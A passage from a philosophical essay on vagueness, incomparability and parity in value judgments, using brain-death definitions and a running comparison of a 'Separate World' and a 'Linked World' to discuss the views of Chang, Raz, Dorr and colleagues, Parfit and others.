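Medicine has already faced this kind of problem. Until the mid-twentieth century, a dying person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity normally stopped within minutes of one another, so doctors rarely had to say which one marked death. But a mechanical ventilator can keep oxygen flowing to a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working, and the heart may then go on beating for days or longer. The patient is warm and has a pulse, but will never wake up or breathe unaided.

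In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed "irreversible coma" as a new criterion for death. Doctors had to check that the patient did not respond even to intense pain, had no reflexes, and did not breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, would give further confirmation. Doctors also had to rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee said the change was needed because keeping these patients on ventilators burdened families and hospitals, and because outdated criteria could lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

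Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law for American states, a person is dead if either their circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain" have irreversibly stopped. Most states adopted it or something similar. Doctors then knew when they could declare death, switch off a ventilator or remove organs, and courts could date a death.

The dispute about whether these patients are dead continued. Defenders of the new criterion had argued that a body without a working brain is no longer an organism, because the brain makes the body's parts work together. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases of patients whose bodies had survived long after doctors diagnosed brain death, one of them for more than 14 years. Such bodies can heal wounds and fight infections, and children's bodies can grow. In 2008 the US President's Council on Bioethics accepted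 that the old argument was doubtful. Most of its members still defended the criterion, but argued instead that an organism has to interact with its surroundings to keep itself alive, and that these patients can no longer do so.

The rule also left some cases unsettled. In some patients who meet all the usual tests for brain death, part of the brain still regulates hormones, so it is not literally true that "all functions" have stopped. British doctors require only the permanent loss of the brain stem's functions. New Jersey lets families reject the brain-based criterion on religious grounds. In 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where doctors treated her as a living patient until 2018, and the two states issued death certificates more than four years apart. An attempt to revise the American model law stalled in 2023 because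 its drafters could not agree.

Shewmon's cases undermined one argument for the criterion, and better tests made mistaken diagnoses less likely. But two doctors could agree about everything that was happening and would happen in a patient's body and still disagree about whether the patient was dead. Some doctors would say that death is a biological event with its own boundary, so the 1968 committee was either right or wrong about where it lies. Others would say that the old concept did not settle whether such patients were dead, and that the committee supplied an answer.

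The committee's practical reasons make more sense on the second view. The need for organs isn't evidence that a patient is dead, but it can be a reason to choose one legal definition of death over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point by Hrafn Asgeirsson about judges. In a borderline case, a judge is no better than anyone else at telling whether something *is* drunk driving, but a judge who knows what the legislature intended may be better at telling whether it *should count* as drunk driving. A reviewer could reasonably decide what should count as friendship for a trial, but it would be a mistake to cite the result later as a discovery that friendship survives.

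### True on every sharpening

According to supervaluationists, a claim about a borderline case is true if it is true on every sharpening of the vague words, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither otherwise. If "important" is vague in the running example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is a sharpening, and they would classify claims about the two worlds as follows.

| Claim | Weights at which it is true | Status |
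|---|---|---|
| The Separate World is better than the Linked World. | Above 5/9 | Neither true nor false |
| The two worlds are equally good. | Exactly 5/9 | Neither true nor false |
| One world is better, or they are equally good. | All | True |
| The improved Separate World is better than the original. | All | True |
| Neither original world is better, and the improved Separate World is not better than the Linked World. | None | False |

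The third row is strange because it is true that one of three relations holds, but not true of any particular relation that it holds. Similarly, in the series of societies linked for more and more minutes, supervaluationists accept that there is a last minute at which people are still autonomous, because every sharpening of "autonomous" draws a line somewhere. But they hold that it is not true of any particular minute that it is the last. Critics find it odd to say that there is such a minute and also that there is no sharp boundary.

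The last row is the claim that the small improvement argument needs. As the earlier arithmetic showed, no weight makes this claim true, so the argument fails on every sharpening. A supervaluationist can explain why the argument looks so convincing. Neither version of the Separate World is *definitely* better than the Linked World, and it is easy to mistake this for the claim that neither is better.

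On this theory, inquiry can still narrow the range. If the reviewer found that anyone who understood the issues would reject weights below 0.57, the Separate World would be definitely better. But the reviewer cannot use inquiry to choose among the remaining weights, because there is nothing left to discover about them. The reviewer can adopt 0.6 as a working rule, but the resulting verdict would depend on that choice. It is also hard to see why 0.4 should be admissible and 0.399 not, so "admissible" seems to be vague as well, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

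### A boundary nobody can know

Epistemicists keep ordinary logic, on which every claim is either true or false. They conclude that there is a last minute at which people in the series are autonomous, and that we cannot know which it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, explains this ignorance by how words get their meanings. The boundary of a word depends on how huge numbers of people use it, and it shifts unpredictably when usage shifts. Suppose someone guesses correctly that "bald" means having fewer than 3,832 hairs. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 3,831 and the same guess would have been wrong. The guess is right only by luck, so it is not knowledge.

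Applied to "important", this would mean that one weight between 0.4 and 0.7 is correct, but a reviewer who chose it could not know it was correct. The small improvement argument would then fail, because it fails whenever there is one correct weight.

Epistemicists argue that if value concepts have sharp, unknowable boundaries, there is no zone where no ranking holds. Suppose "a good future" has a sharp boundary, with the Separate World just inside it and the Linked World just outside. A good future is surely better than one that is not good, so the Separate World is better, even if nobody could tell. Pairs like this would occur throughout the supposed zone. The argument assumes that "good" has a sharp boundary, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

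No trial or further reflection could remove this kind of ignorance, unlike ignorance about whether friendship would survive. But epistemicists can still assign probabilities to the possible weights, so the earlier calculation with equally likely weights applies here too. Stephen Schiffer denies that probabilities work this way for vague claims. He holds that if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, we should be as confident that he is both as we are of each claim separately, which breaks the ordinary rules of probability.

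### Unsettled in the world itself

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that if moral facts are independent of what people think and say, neither language nor ignorance can explain moral vagueness. The vagueness must then be "ontic", meaning it lies in the world. It would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a language with exactly the words needed to describe how things fundamentally are.

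In one of Schoenfield's examples, a father is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for a second but not for five minutes. May he look away for 30 seconds, or 31? In another example, Cheryl and her partner agonise over whether it is permissible to end a pregnancy at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist brings them detailed surveys of how people in their community use the word "permissible". The couple, both experts in the philosophy of language, study the data all night and work out that the word applies to their case, and they are relieved because they now know that the abortion is permissible.

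This is a ridiculous way to settle a moral question, though a sensible way to settle whether somebody is bald. But it should work if small changes in usage shift the boundary of "permissible". Many accounts of vagueness as a feature of language imply that such changes shift it, and Williamson's explanation of our ignorance depends on the same claim.

Suppose then that small changes in usage do not shift the boundary, because "permissible" refers to something in the world that does not depend on how people use the word. If that thing is precise, the word is not vague. If the word is still vague, that must be because the moral facts themselves do not fix a boundary, and even someone who knew everything would not find one.

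The argument depends on a strong form of moral realism, and Schoenfield says that readers who cannot accept vagueness in the world may take the argument as a reason to reject such realism or to deny that morality is vague. Schoenfield also argues by elimination and does not answer the standing objections to ontic vagueness. Hawthorne (2022) argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that several recent arguments against the epistemicist treatment of moral vagueness fail. But the story about the anthropologist is hard to dismiss, and it is useful even without the rest of the argument.

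If the anthropologist found that nearly everyone would call two linked residents "friends", that would mostly settle whether the word applies to them. The reviewer still would not know whether their relationship is worth as much as friendship has been until now. Nor would a survey of how people use "important" show how much autonomy a future may give up for connection. If Schoenfield is right, there may be no exact answer to find, though inquiry could still show that a given future clearly gives up too much or clearly does not.

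## Incomparability: when no value relation holds

If "important" is vague, it may be unsettled whether the Separate World is better than the Linked World. But if the two worlds are incomparable, it is definitely false that the Separate World is better than, worse than or as good as the Linked World, or that any other value relation holds between them.

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang defines two things as incomparable in some respect if it is false that any positive, basic, binary value relation holds between them in that respect. A relation is positive if it describes how two things compare, basic if it belongs to a set of relations that together cover every way two things can compare, and binary if it holds between exactly two things. In 1997 Chang used a wider definition that also counted pairs for which it is unsettled whether any such relation holds.

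The definition deliberately does not list the basic relations. Chang imagines someone who believes that "better" and "worse" are the only two. Offered two identical bowls of ice cream, this person finds that neither tastes better and concludes that the bowls cannot be compared in taste. Most people would say this person has overlooked a third relation, "equally good". But someone who recognises only three relations might be making the same kind of mistake. Trichotomy therefore needs an argument, although many philosophers have built it into their definition of incomparability.

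So the small improvement argument, if it works, shows only that neither world is better and that they are not equally good. To conclude that they are incomparable, the reviewer has to add trichotomy. Anyone who believes in a fourth relation, as Chang does, can accept the whole argument and still hold that the worlds are comparable. A defender of incomparability needs to either defend trichotomy or find a different argument, and when Chang surveyed seven types of argument in 1997, she found none of them compelling.

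### Many values and no exchange rate

Arguments for incomparability usually start from value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values. On this view, autonomy and connection are separate goods rather than two sources of a single good, such as pleasure. It does not follow that they cannot be compared, because things can be ranked without a common unit, as with the apple pie and the lifetime's achievement. Chang adds that a notable example of one value can plausibly be compared with a feeble example of another. If the Linked World ended loneliness and required people to share only one memory a year, the reviewer could easily rank it first.

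Pluralists can also accept the principle Hedden and Muñoz defend in *Dimensions of Value*, that one thing is better overall than another if it is better on one dimension of value and at least as good on all the others. By this principle, the improved Separate World, with 8.5 for autonomy instead of 8, is better than the original, without anyone having to weigh autonomy against connection. The principle doesn't rank the Separate World against the Linked World, because each is better on one dimension.

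Incomparability follows only with a further premise about trade-offs. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject the resulting argument in *The case for comparability*, and find versions of it in Derek Parfit, John Maynard Keynes, Amartya Sen and Hans Kamp. In Kamp's example, Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Both abilities count towards being clever, and we have no rule for weighing one against the other. On this argument, if either were cleverer, or they were equally clever, some particular way of weighing the two abilities would have to explain it. But there is no reason to favour any particular way, so neither is cleverer and they are not equally clever.

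The same reasoning applies to the weight *w*, but it does not clearly lead to incomparability, because people who hold the rival views can accept most of it. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking can say that one weight is correct and that we do not know why. Someone who thinks "clever" is vague can agree that nothing favours one weighting and conclude that it is unsettled who is cleverer. Kamp's wording fits this second reading at least as well. He writes that neither man is truly the cleverer "before any decision has been made", which suggests that people could settle the question by making the word more precise.

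### Friendship and money

Raz offers a different kind of argument, that incomparability is part of what certain goods are. Chang (2001) illustrates it in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars to end your friendship with Eve. Most people would refuse and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. According to Raz, someone who did not react this way would be incapable of friendship, because social conventions make such reactions part of what friendship is.

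These reactions symbolise a high regard for friendship, and Raz thinks they can do so only because of what friends believe about friendship and money. Chang reconstructs the next step as an argument by elimination. A belief that friendship is worth less than money could not express a high regard for friendship. A belief that they are equally valuable would express just as high a regard for money. Anyone who believed that friendship is worth more should be glad to buy a friendship at the right price, but people object to buying friends as well as to selling them. The only belief left is that friendship and money are incomparable. Raz concludes that people must believe this to have friends.

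"Money" here means the ordinary things it buys, such as a new car or a cruise, but not an operation that would save your mother's life. Raz also accepts that people trade friendship away indirectly. Someone can take a better-paid job in another city and see much less of a friend without showing any lack of respect. Taking cash not to see the friend is different because of what it symbolises.

On Raz's view, the belief that friendship and money are incomparable is true for the people who hold it. A person who says that money matters more to them than friends cannot have friends, but is not mistaken. There is no neutral standpoint from which the two are either comparable or incomparable.

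Chang first objects with a case in which the billionaire offers one dollar. You might judge that your friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar, or than the box of Cracker Jack it would buy. That judgment surely does not disqualify you from being Eve's friend, and a real friend could hardly avoid making it. In a second case, somebody asks you whether friendship can be compared with money, a question you have never considered. Being willing to give Eve up for a dollar would show that you did not know what friendship was, but your answer to a philosophical question about comparability could not show that you had never had a friend.

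Chang also points out that Raz considers only beliefs about how friendship and money compare. People might refuse the million dollars because of a belief about friendship alone, for instance that friends owe each other loyalty. A simpler explanation of why people do not try to buy friends is that a companion who was there for the payment would not be a friend. Chang suggests that Raz has mistaken "emphatic comparability" for incomparability. A higher good, such as friendship, can be so emphatically better than a lower one that comparing them seems insulting, even though the comparison is easy.

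Elizabeth Anderson argues on pragmatic grounds that people compare things for a purpose, and that where a comparison would have no point, there is no fact about which thing is better. Chang agrees that some comparisons are pointless. There is usually no reason to ask whether the *Mona Lisa* is more beautiful than *Guernica* in the abstract, but a curator choosing one of them for an exhibition has a good reason to compare them. Anderson also thinks that norms of rationality can guide people who have to choose between incomparable goods. Someone torn between a parent and a friend, for example, could ask what they owe to each without ranking the two. Chang objects that Anderson misunderstands what comparability requires, and in particular confuses comparing two things with measuring them in a common unit.

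Neither argument transfers easily to the two worlds. Raz's depends on conventions, which he finds in sources such as shared beliefs, folklore and high culture. In the Linked World, where everyone knows everyone's secrets, the conventions that now surround friendship might disappear, along with the reactions Raz relies on. If incomparability holds only for people who take part in a practice, then friendship and whatever replaces it could be incomparable for the reviewer but comparable for residents who have never had a friend in the old sense. On Raz's view, neither the reviewer nor the residents would be mistaken, and it would be unclear whose standpoint to use in judging a future for humanity as a whole.

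Approving a plan is also more like moving away for a job than like taking the billionaire's money. The Linked World would change friendship as part of a much wider change in how people live, and it offers closeness to other people in return, not cash. Raz allows trade-offs like this. His argument would apply more directly if a planner offered people money to cut off their friends.

Anderson's argument is weaker still here, because the reviewer must choose between the two worlds and so has an obvious reason to compare them. The reviewer could follow Anderson's other suggestion and rely on a norm, such as refusing any plan that would link people without their consent. This might settle what to do, but it would not show that the worlds are incomparable.

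### Good and bad in a single option

Critics of the small improvement argument can always say that the improvement was too small to detect in such a difficult comparison. This reply looks weaker if the reviewer can't rank the two worlds even after a huge improvement. In the running example, the reviewer still could not rank them after the Separate World's autonomy was raised from 8 to a perfect 10.

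A huge improvement can also reveal a difficulty in evaluating a single option, if the option mixes something very good with something very bad. Suppose the reviewer sets the Separate World aside and asks only whether changing from life as it is now to the Linked World would be good overall. The end of loneliness counts in favour of the change and the loss of authorship counts against it. The change may seem neither good nor bad overall, so the reviewer might call it neutral or close to neutral. But if it were, adding a huge benefit, such as decades of extra healthy life for everyone, should make it clearly good. If the reviewer still could not call it good, the original change would be neither good, nor bad, nor even roughly neutral.

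The reviewer would then face the difficulty even if the planner had proposed nothing else. This does not prove that the change is incomparable with leaving things as they are, because vagueness can produce the same pattern if the range of admissible weights is wide enough, and someone who denies incomparability can insist that some positive relation holds even here. But if two options can be comparable when one of them is neither positive, negative nor close to neutral, then comparability requires so little that learning the options were comparable would hardly help the reviewer decide.

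### The case against incomparability

The most ambitious denial of incomparability comes from the logic of comparative words. Dorr and colleagues defend a principle, Comparability, for every comparative in ordinary language, from "taller" to "more beautiful". According to this principle, if two things are each at least as *F* as themselves, then one is at least as *F* as the other. The condition excludes things that the word does not apply to. The number five has no colour, so it is not at least as blue as itself, and the principle does not require it to be more blue than the sky, less blue or equally blue.

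Comparability, together with standard principles about comparatives, implies trichotomy. It therefore rules out parity as well as incomparability, and Dorr and colleagues count Chang among their opponents.

Their first argument for it is that it explains inferences that people make without hesitation. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", people infer that Kyle's is better, and from "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's", they infer that Kyle's is at least as good. If the two papers were incomparable, both inferences would have a true premise and a false conclusion, yet they seem valid even for a word like "good", which combines many qualities. People don't reason this way with every relation. For example, nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor from the fact that my carburettor is not part of your computer.

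People who compare two papers do not seem to assume that the papers can be ranked, though an opponent could say that they do. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting the comparison after "if", where speakers usually still assume whatever they would assume in saying the sentence on its own. Someone who says "Even if Sue stops smoking, she will have many risk factors" still assumes that Sue smokes. But "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−" sounds natural even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, so that it is unclear how they compare overall.

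The second argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another is not, then the first is better than the second. Epistemicists relied on the same thought in arguing that no zone without a ranking can exist around a sharp boundary of "a good future". Dorr and colleagues do not need the rest of the epistemicist view. They assume only that each thing either is good or is not, which supervaluationists also accept. Their example uses careers as a clarinettist that differ by $10 in annual salary, but the argument works in the same way for worlds:

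1. Line up a long series of Separate Worlds, from dreadful to superb, each slightly better than the one before.
2. If the small improvement argument shows that some worlds are incomparable, similar reasoning should apply all along the series. For any two neighbours, there will be some version of the Linked World that is incomparable with both.
3. Two incomparable worlds must either both be good or both not be good. If only one of them were good, it would be better by Strong Monotonicity, and the two would be comparable.
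4. So any two neighbours in the series are either both good or both not good. If the superb world is good, the dreadful one is good too.

The conclusion is absurd. The argument looks like the sorites paradox, but it uses incomparability and Strong Monotonicity to derive, rather than assume, that a slight improvement can never turn a world that is not good into a good one.

Defenders of incomparability have two possible replies. The first is to deny the second step by saying that the chain breaks at the boundary of "good", where no version of the Linked World is incomparable with worlds on both sides. But autonomy is no easier to weigh against connection at that point than anywhere else. "Very good" and "one of the best" support inferences of the same kind, so each would need its own break. We can also draw the line for "very good" in many places, and each would need a break too. With so many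 breaks, little or no incomparability would be left.

The other option is to reject Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) responds to the arguments based on this principle and defends the possibility of incomparability.

One reason to doubt the principle is that some concepts impose several requirements at once. Suppose again that "intelligent" means scoring at least 51 on both a numerical and a verbal test. Flo scores 51 on both, while Gus scores 100 on one and 50 on the other. Flo is intelligent and Gus is not, but few people would conclude that Flo is more intelligent than Gus. Dorr and colleagues could reply that the stipulation has changed the meaning of "intelligent" but not that of "more intelligent", so the example does not test their principle.

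"A good future" might work in a similar way without any stipulation, if a future needs a minimum of both autonomy and connection to be good at all. The Separate World could then meet both minimums and the Linked World fall short on autonomy, even though neither world was better. This position is uncomfortable, because a reviewer who had concluded that only one of the worlds was a good future would normally take that as a decisive reason to approve it.

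Comparability has uncomfortable consequences too. In *Consequences of comparability* (2021), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more, and "likes more" is a comparative. Given Comparability, everyone, however torn they feel, either prefers one of the two worlds or is indifferent between them. On this view, a reviewer who reports neither attitude has confused not knowing their attitude with not having one. They also conclude that there is almost always a single thing a person ought to do. They recognise that some readers will take these results as reasons to reject Comparability.

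*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives a separate argument against incomparability that does not depend on how people use comparative words. It shows that, given some background assumptions, anyone who accepts incomparability must reject at least one of two plausible principles about gambles. The first is that a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people a clearly better prospect and everyone else an equally good one.

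Dorr and colleagues collect inferences that are hard to explain away, and these make it risky to argue for incomparability from intuitions about particular pairs. They think that apparent cases of incomparability are really borderline cases of vague words. On their view, one of the three standard relations would hold between the two worlds, but the reviewer could still be unable to say which.

### Choosing between incomparable options

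According to a view associated with Sen and Raz, which Chang calls "maximalism", a choice is justified as long as no available alternative is better. If the two worlds are incomparable, neither is better than the other, so on this view the reviewer may approve either one, at least when considering this choice alone. The reviewer still may not approve a version of the Separate World with less autonomy and nothing to make up for it while the original is available. If leaving things as they are would be worse than both worlds, the reviewer also may not reject both.

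Chang defends a stricter view, comparativism, on which a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. In Chang's example, the judge of a piano competition gives first prize to Anastice, and Beatrice demands to know why. The judge cannot justify the decision by saying that Anastice played the judge's favourite Chopin, because the prize is for musical talent. Praising Anastice's phrasing is not enough either, since Beatrice's may have been even more delightful. The judge has to say how the two pianists compare in talent, and if they are incomparable in talent, the judge cannot justify the choice.

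Comparativists therefore treat equal options and incomparable options differently, even though a chooser might toss a coin in both cases. Chang borrows the term "picking" from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser for an arbitrary selection between equally good options, such as two identical tins of soup. The chooser has enough reason to take either tin, and may take whichever they like. Chang uses "plumping" for an arbitrary selection between incomparable options, where the chooser's reasons, all things considered, support taking neither.

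| How the options compare | What the reasons support | What the chooser does |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Most reason to take the better one | Chooses it |
| They are equally good | Sufficient reason to take either | Picks |
| They are incomparable | Neither most nor sufficient reason to take either | Plumps |

Chang suggests that plumping may be like grabbing the nearest food after a long fast. It is more plausibly like the radically free choices described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought that people choose between ways of being without reasons or values to guide them. If incomparability is common, much of human life consists of such choices.

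Maximalism avoids that conclusion, but Chang thinks its appeal rests on a confusion. An option that no alternative beats seems justified because it appears to have survived comparison with the others. Chang replies that incomparable options were never compared in the first place. The law is a misleading model for practical reason because it permits people to brush their teeth as often as they like simply by not regulating toothbrushing. Practical reason covers everything people do deliberately, so an action cannot be justified merely because it falls outside its scope.

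A chooser can say more about incomparable options than this reply implies. Unlike someone deciding how often to brush their teeth without any rule, the reviewer has strong reasons for each world, and Raz seems to allow people to act on such reasons even when they do not outweigh the reasons on the other side. A reviewer who approved the Linked World could truthfully say they did so because it would end loneliness. But if a supporter of the Separate World asked, as Beatrice might, why ending loneliness should count for more than keeping people's ideas and decisions their own, the reviewer would have no answer. A maximalist would still consider the approval justified, but a comparativist would not.

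## Parity: comparable, but neither better, worse nor equal

Comparativists think a reviewer can justify choosing between the Separate World and the Linked World only if the two are comparable. On Chang's theory, they can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good, because they may be on a par. A reviewer could then have enough reason to approve either one.

### A difference with size but no direction

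*Hard Choices* explains parity through the idea of a difference in value. Two things are comparable if there is a difference in value between them, even a difference of zero, and incomparable if there is none. The difference may have a direction, meaning that it favours one of them, and it may have a size. Lemon sorbet tastes better than mud, so the difference in tastiness favours the sorbet, and it is larger than the difference between lemon and pineapple sorbet. The difference between a bowl of sorbet and itself is zero and has no direction.

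The sorbet and a slice of apple pie are both delicious, and the difference in value between them may favour neither. Even then, it seems wrong to say that the difference is zero, as it is between the sorbet and itself. If it isn't zero, the difference has a size but no direction, and the two desserts are on a par.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one side? | Is its size above zero? | Applied to the two worlds |
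|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes | The Separate World is the better future. |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes | The Linked World is the better future. |
| A and B are equally good | No | No | They are as close in value as a world and its exact copy. |
| A and B are on a par | No | Yes | They differ in value, but the difference favours neither. |

The last row is puzzling if we picture values as quantities. Chang points out that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure overall than a generous slice of pie. With a normal bowl of sorbet, the difference may no longer favour the pie, but a sharp, cold pleasure is still very unlike a warm, sweet one. We can compare the sizes of such differences without units, by ranking them. Chang suggests in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that Mozart and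 Michelangelo may differ less in creativity than Mozart and a very bad sculptor do.

*Hard Choices* also says that two things are on a par if they are very different in quality but "in the same neighborhood" of value overall. The two worlds clearly meet the first half of this condition. The second half is harder to check, because Chang explains "the same neighborhood" as meaning that the difference favours neither side, so a reviewer would already have to know that neither world is better. Grades do not provide an independent test. Two essays that both deserve a B are roughly in the same neighbourhood, but Chang concedes that one can still be better than the other, in which case the neighbourhood was too large. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking can likewise say that one of the two worlds is better and that the neighbourhood containing them is too large.

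In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson (2007) doubts that a difference can have size without direction. Chang had compared parity to distance in 1997, noting that London is 345 air miles from Glasgow, which is not the same as being 345 miles north or south of it. Carlson replies that distance belongs to a pair of cities, so one city cannot have more distance than another, though it can be bigger. Cities do differ in things that each has to some degree, such as how far north it is, but those differences have a direction. Chang could say that things on a par differ only in the quality of their value, but then they look more like incomparable things than comparable ones. *Hard Choices* avoids this result by having quality and quantity jointly determine a single difference, but we still do not know how they combine.

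The logic of parity is clearer. If one thing is on a par with another, the second is on a par with the first, but nothing is on a par with itself. Parity is also not transitive. The improved Separate World may be on a par with the Linked World, and the Linked World with the original Separate World, yet the improved version is better than the original. This affects how a reviewer should read a planner's report that one plan is safer than another and on a par with it in every other respect. The safer plan is better in one respect and worse in none, but Chang points out that it need not be better overall.

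### The chaining argument

None of this shows that any two things are on a par. Chang argues for that by elimination. The small improvement argument is supposed to show that, for some pairs, neither item is better and the two are not equal. The chaining argument is supposed to show that the items are still comparable. Chang also argues, as part of a wider dispute about vagueness, that such pairs are not merely borderline cases of "better".

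The main example compares Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. Imagine a series of sculptors that begins with Talentlessi, Chang's name for a very bad one, and ends with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which we can simplify as follows:

1. Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, not less creative, and not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is far more creative.
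3. Each sculptor in the series differs from the next only by a small change in one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, Mozart is comparable with the next.
5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although none of the usual three relations holds between them. Some fourth relation must hold.

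We can build a similar series for the two worlds by lowering the Separate World's autonomy score. If that score is 6.1 instead of 8, the Linked World has the higher total at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7, so the two are clearly comparable. Raising the score in nineteen steps of 0.1 then restores the original Separate World. If no single step can make the worlds incomparable, the original worlds are comparable too.

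The argument needs only one suitable series, and the series of sculptors seems to be one. A suitable series may not exist in every case, because enough small changes of one kind can bring in a value of another kind. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600, which was then the average income of the richest 1% of American households. At some point the career also offers membership of the upper class, so the steps no longer involve salary alone.

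The fourth step matters more, and Chang accepts that it does not hold everywhere. Suppose we think nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's, so we call one outcome better only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. In the first outcome your well-being is 10 and mine is 9, and in the second yours is 9 and mine is 10. By this rule the two are incomparable. But raising your well-being in the second outcome from 9 to 10 makes it better than the first, so a small change can make incomparable outcomes comparable.

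Chang therefore limits the fourth step to cases where we can balance the relevant respects against each other. She thinks most hard cases do not follow a rule like the one about well-being, though each needs separate examination. This restriction makes the argument weaker against people who think the two worlds are incomparable, because they typically deny that we can balance autonomy against connection.

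### Where comparability might end

The fourth step also resembles the premise of a sorites paradox. One more pound never seems to make a poor person rich, but a million pounds does. Chang replies that an argument can have this form and still be sound. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach by repeatedly adding one is a natural number. "Comparable" also does not seem to come in degrees, as "rich" does, though Chang is not sure that this settles the matter. It probably doesn't, since "dead" does not normally come in degrees either, and doctors still disagree about where to draw its boundary.

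Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that "comparable with Mozart" could still have a vague boundary. Some sculptors would be clearly comparable with Mozart and some, including Michelangelo, would be clearly incomparable with him. For a few in between, it would be unsettled whether they are comparable with him.

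The series of worlds shows how this could happen. When the Separate World's autonomy score is 6.1, the Linked World wins at every weight. At 6.2, the Separate World wins at a weight of 0.7, so there is no longer a verdict. Someone who believes in incomparability can say that comparability ends there, but it would be strange if the highest reasonable weight were exactly 0.7. If it were 0.69, the boundary would move up to about 6.25, and if it were 0.71, the boundary would move down to about 6.04. If nothing settles which weight is the highest reasonable one, no particular step clearly makes the worlds incomparable. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that no step does, just as it would be a mistake to conclude that no number of pounds can make a person rich because no particular pound clearly does.

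If the boundary is sharp, the argument is not a sorites, but its fourth step contradicts the view that Chang wants to refute, on which one small change does make the difference. Anyone who accepts that step has already given up the view and doesn't need the rest of the argument. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also worries that the step begs the question and leaves little room for incomparability. Small changes can connect a very large number of things, so without Chang's restriction the step would make nearly everything comparable.

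Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites. The argument about pounds must have gone wrong somewhere, because millionaires obviously are rich, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Still, a vague boundary explains the appeal of the fourth step at least as well as parity does, so the chaining argument should not persuade someone who starts out believing in incomparability. Chang suspects that the most persuasive case for parity will come from showing that it can do things in philosophy that other notions cannot do, or do less well.

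### Parfit's imprecise equality

Parfit reached a similar idea by a different route. If two painful ordeals are equally intense and one lasts twice as long, it may be exactly twice as bad. But if one is longer and the other more intense, there may be no precise truth about which is worse or by how much. The same can be true of writers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example in which two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but it does not follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. Parfit first called the First Poet and the Novelist roughly equal, and later "imprecisely equally good". He insisted that the imprecision came from neither vague concepts nor ignorance of the facts.

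Parfit sometimes said in conversation that there were six relations: precise and imprecise versions of better, worse and equally good. Chang argues that the third pair differs from the others. Being imprecisely better, as a lifetime's achievement is than a gourmet meal, is a way of being better, but being imprecisely equal is not a way of being equal. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. This doesn't hold for imprecise equality, because the First Poet and the Second may both be imprecisely equal to the Novelist while the Second Poet is better than the First. Chang concludes that Parfit had found a fourth relation and given it a misleading name.

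Chang also questions Parfit's claim that two very different things can never be exactly equally good. Coffee with a splash of whisky and coffee with chocolate give very different kinds of enjoyment. But enjoyment may be so crude a measure that any improvement to either drink would make it the more enjoyable one. In that case, the two original drinks are equally enjoyable. If other pairs of very different things are imprecisely equal, we need four relations, not three. Chang admits the evidence that Parfit believed in only three is mostly circumstantial. The disagreement makes little difference to a reviewer, since Parfit and Chang both think options like these are comparable and that a small improvement need not settle the choice.

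### Parity as permission to prefer either

In 2004, Joshua Gert explained parity in terms of which preferences are permissible. Rabinowicz (2009) develops the idea in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. One thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. Two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one.

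To "prefer" a world here is to be disposed to choose it, not to judge it better. If preferring meant judging better, a reviewer who knew that two worlds were on a par would be permitted to judge one better while knowing that it was not.

Gert's own model gives each thing a range of permissible strengths of preference and compares the ranges. Rabinowicz objects that ranges cannot represent some patterns of better and worse. In the running example, the original Separate World's total runs from 5.60 to 6.80 and the improved version's from 5.80 to 7.15. If "better" requires one range to lie wholly above the other, the improved version is not better than the original, although it wins at every weight. Rabinowicz avoids this by asking instead which orders of preference are permissible. Such an order need not rank every pair, but any weight on autonomy gives each world a total and so ranks all three.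 If every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is permissible, and we leave out ties, there are three orders:

| Weight on autonomy | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 0.40 to about 0.53 | Linked, improved Separate, original Separate |
| About 0.53 to 0.56 | Improved Separate, Linked, original Separate |
| About 0.56 to 0.70 | Improved Separate, original Separate, Linked |

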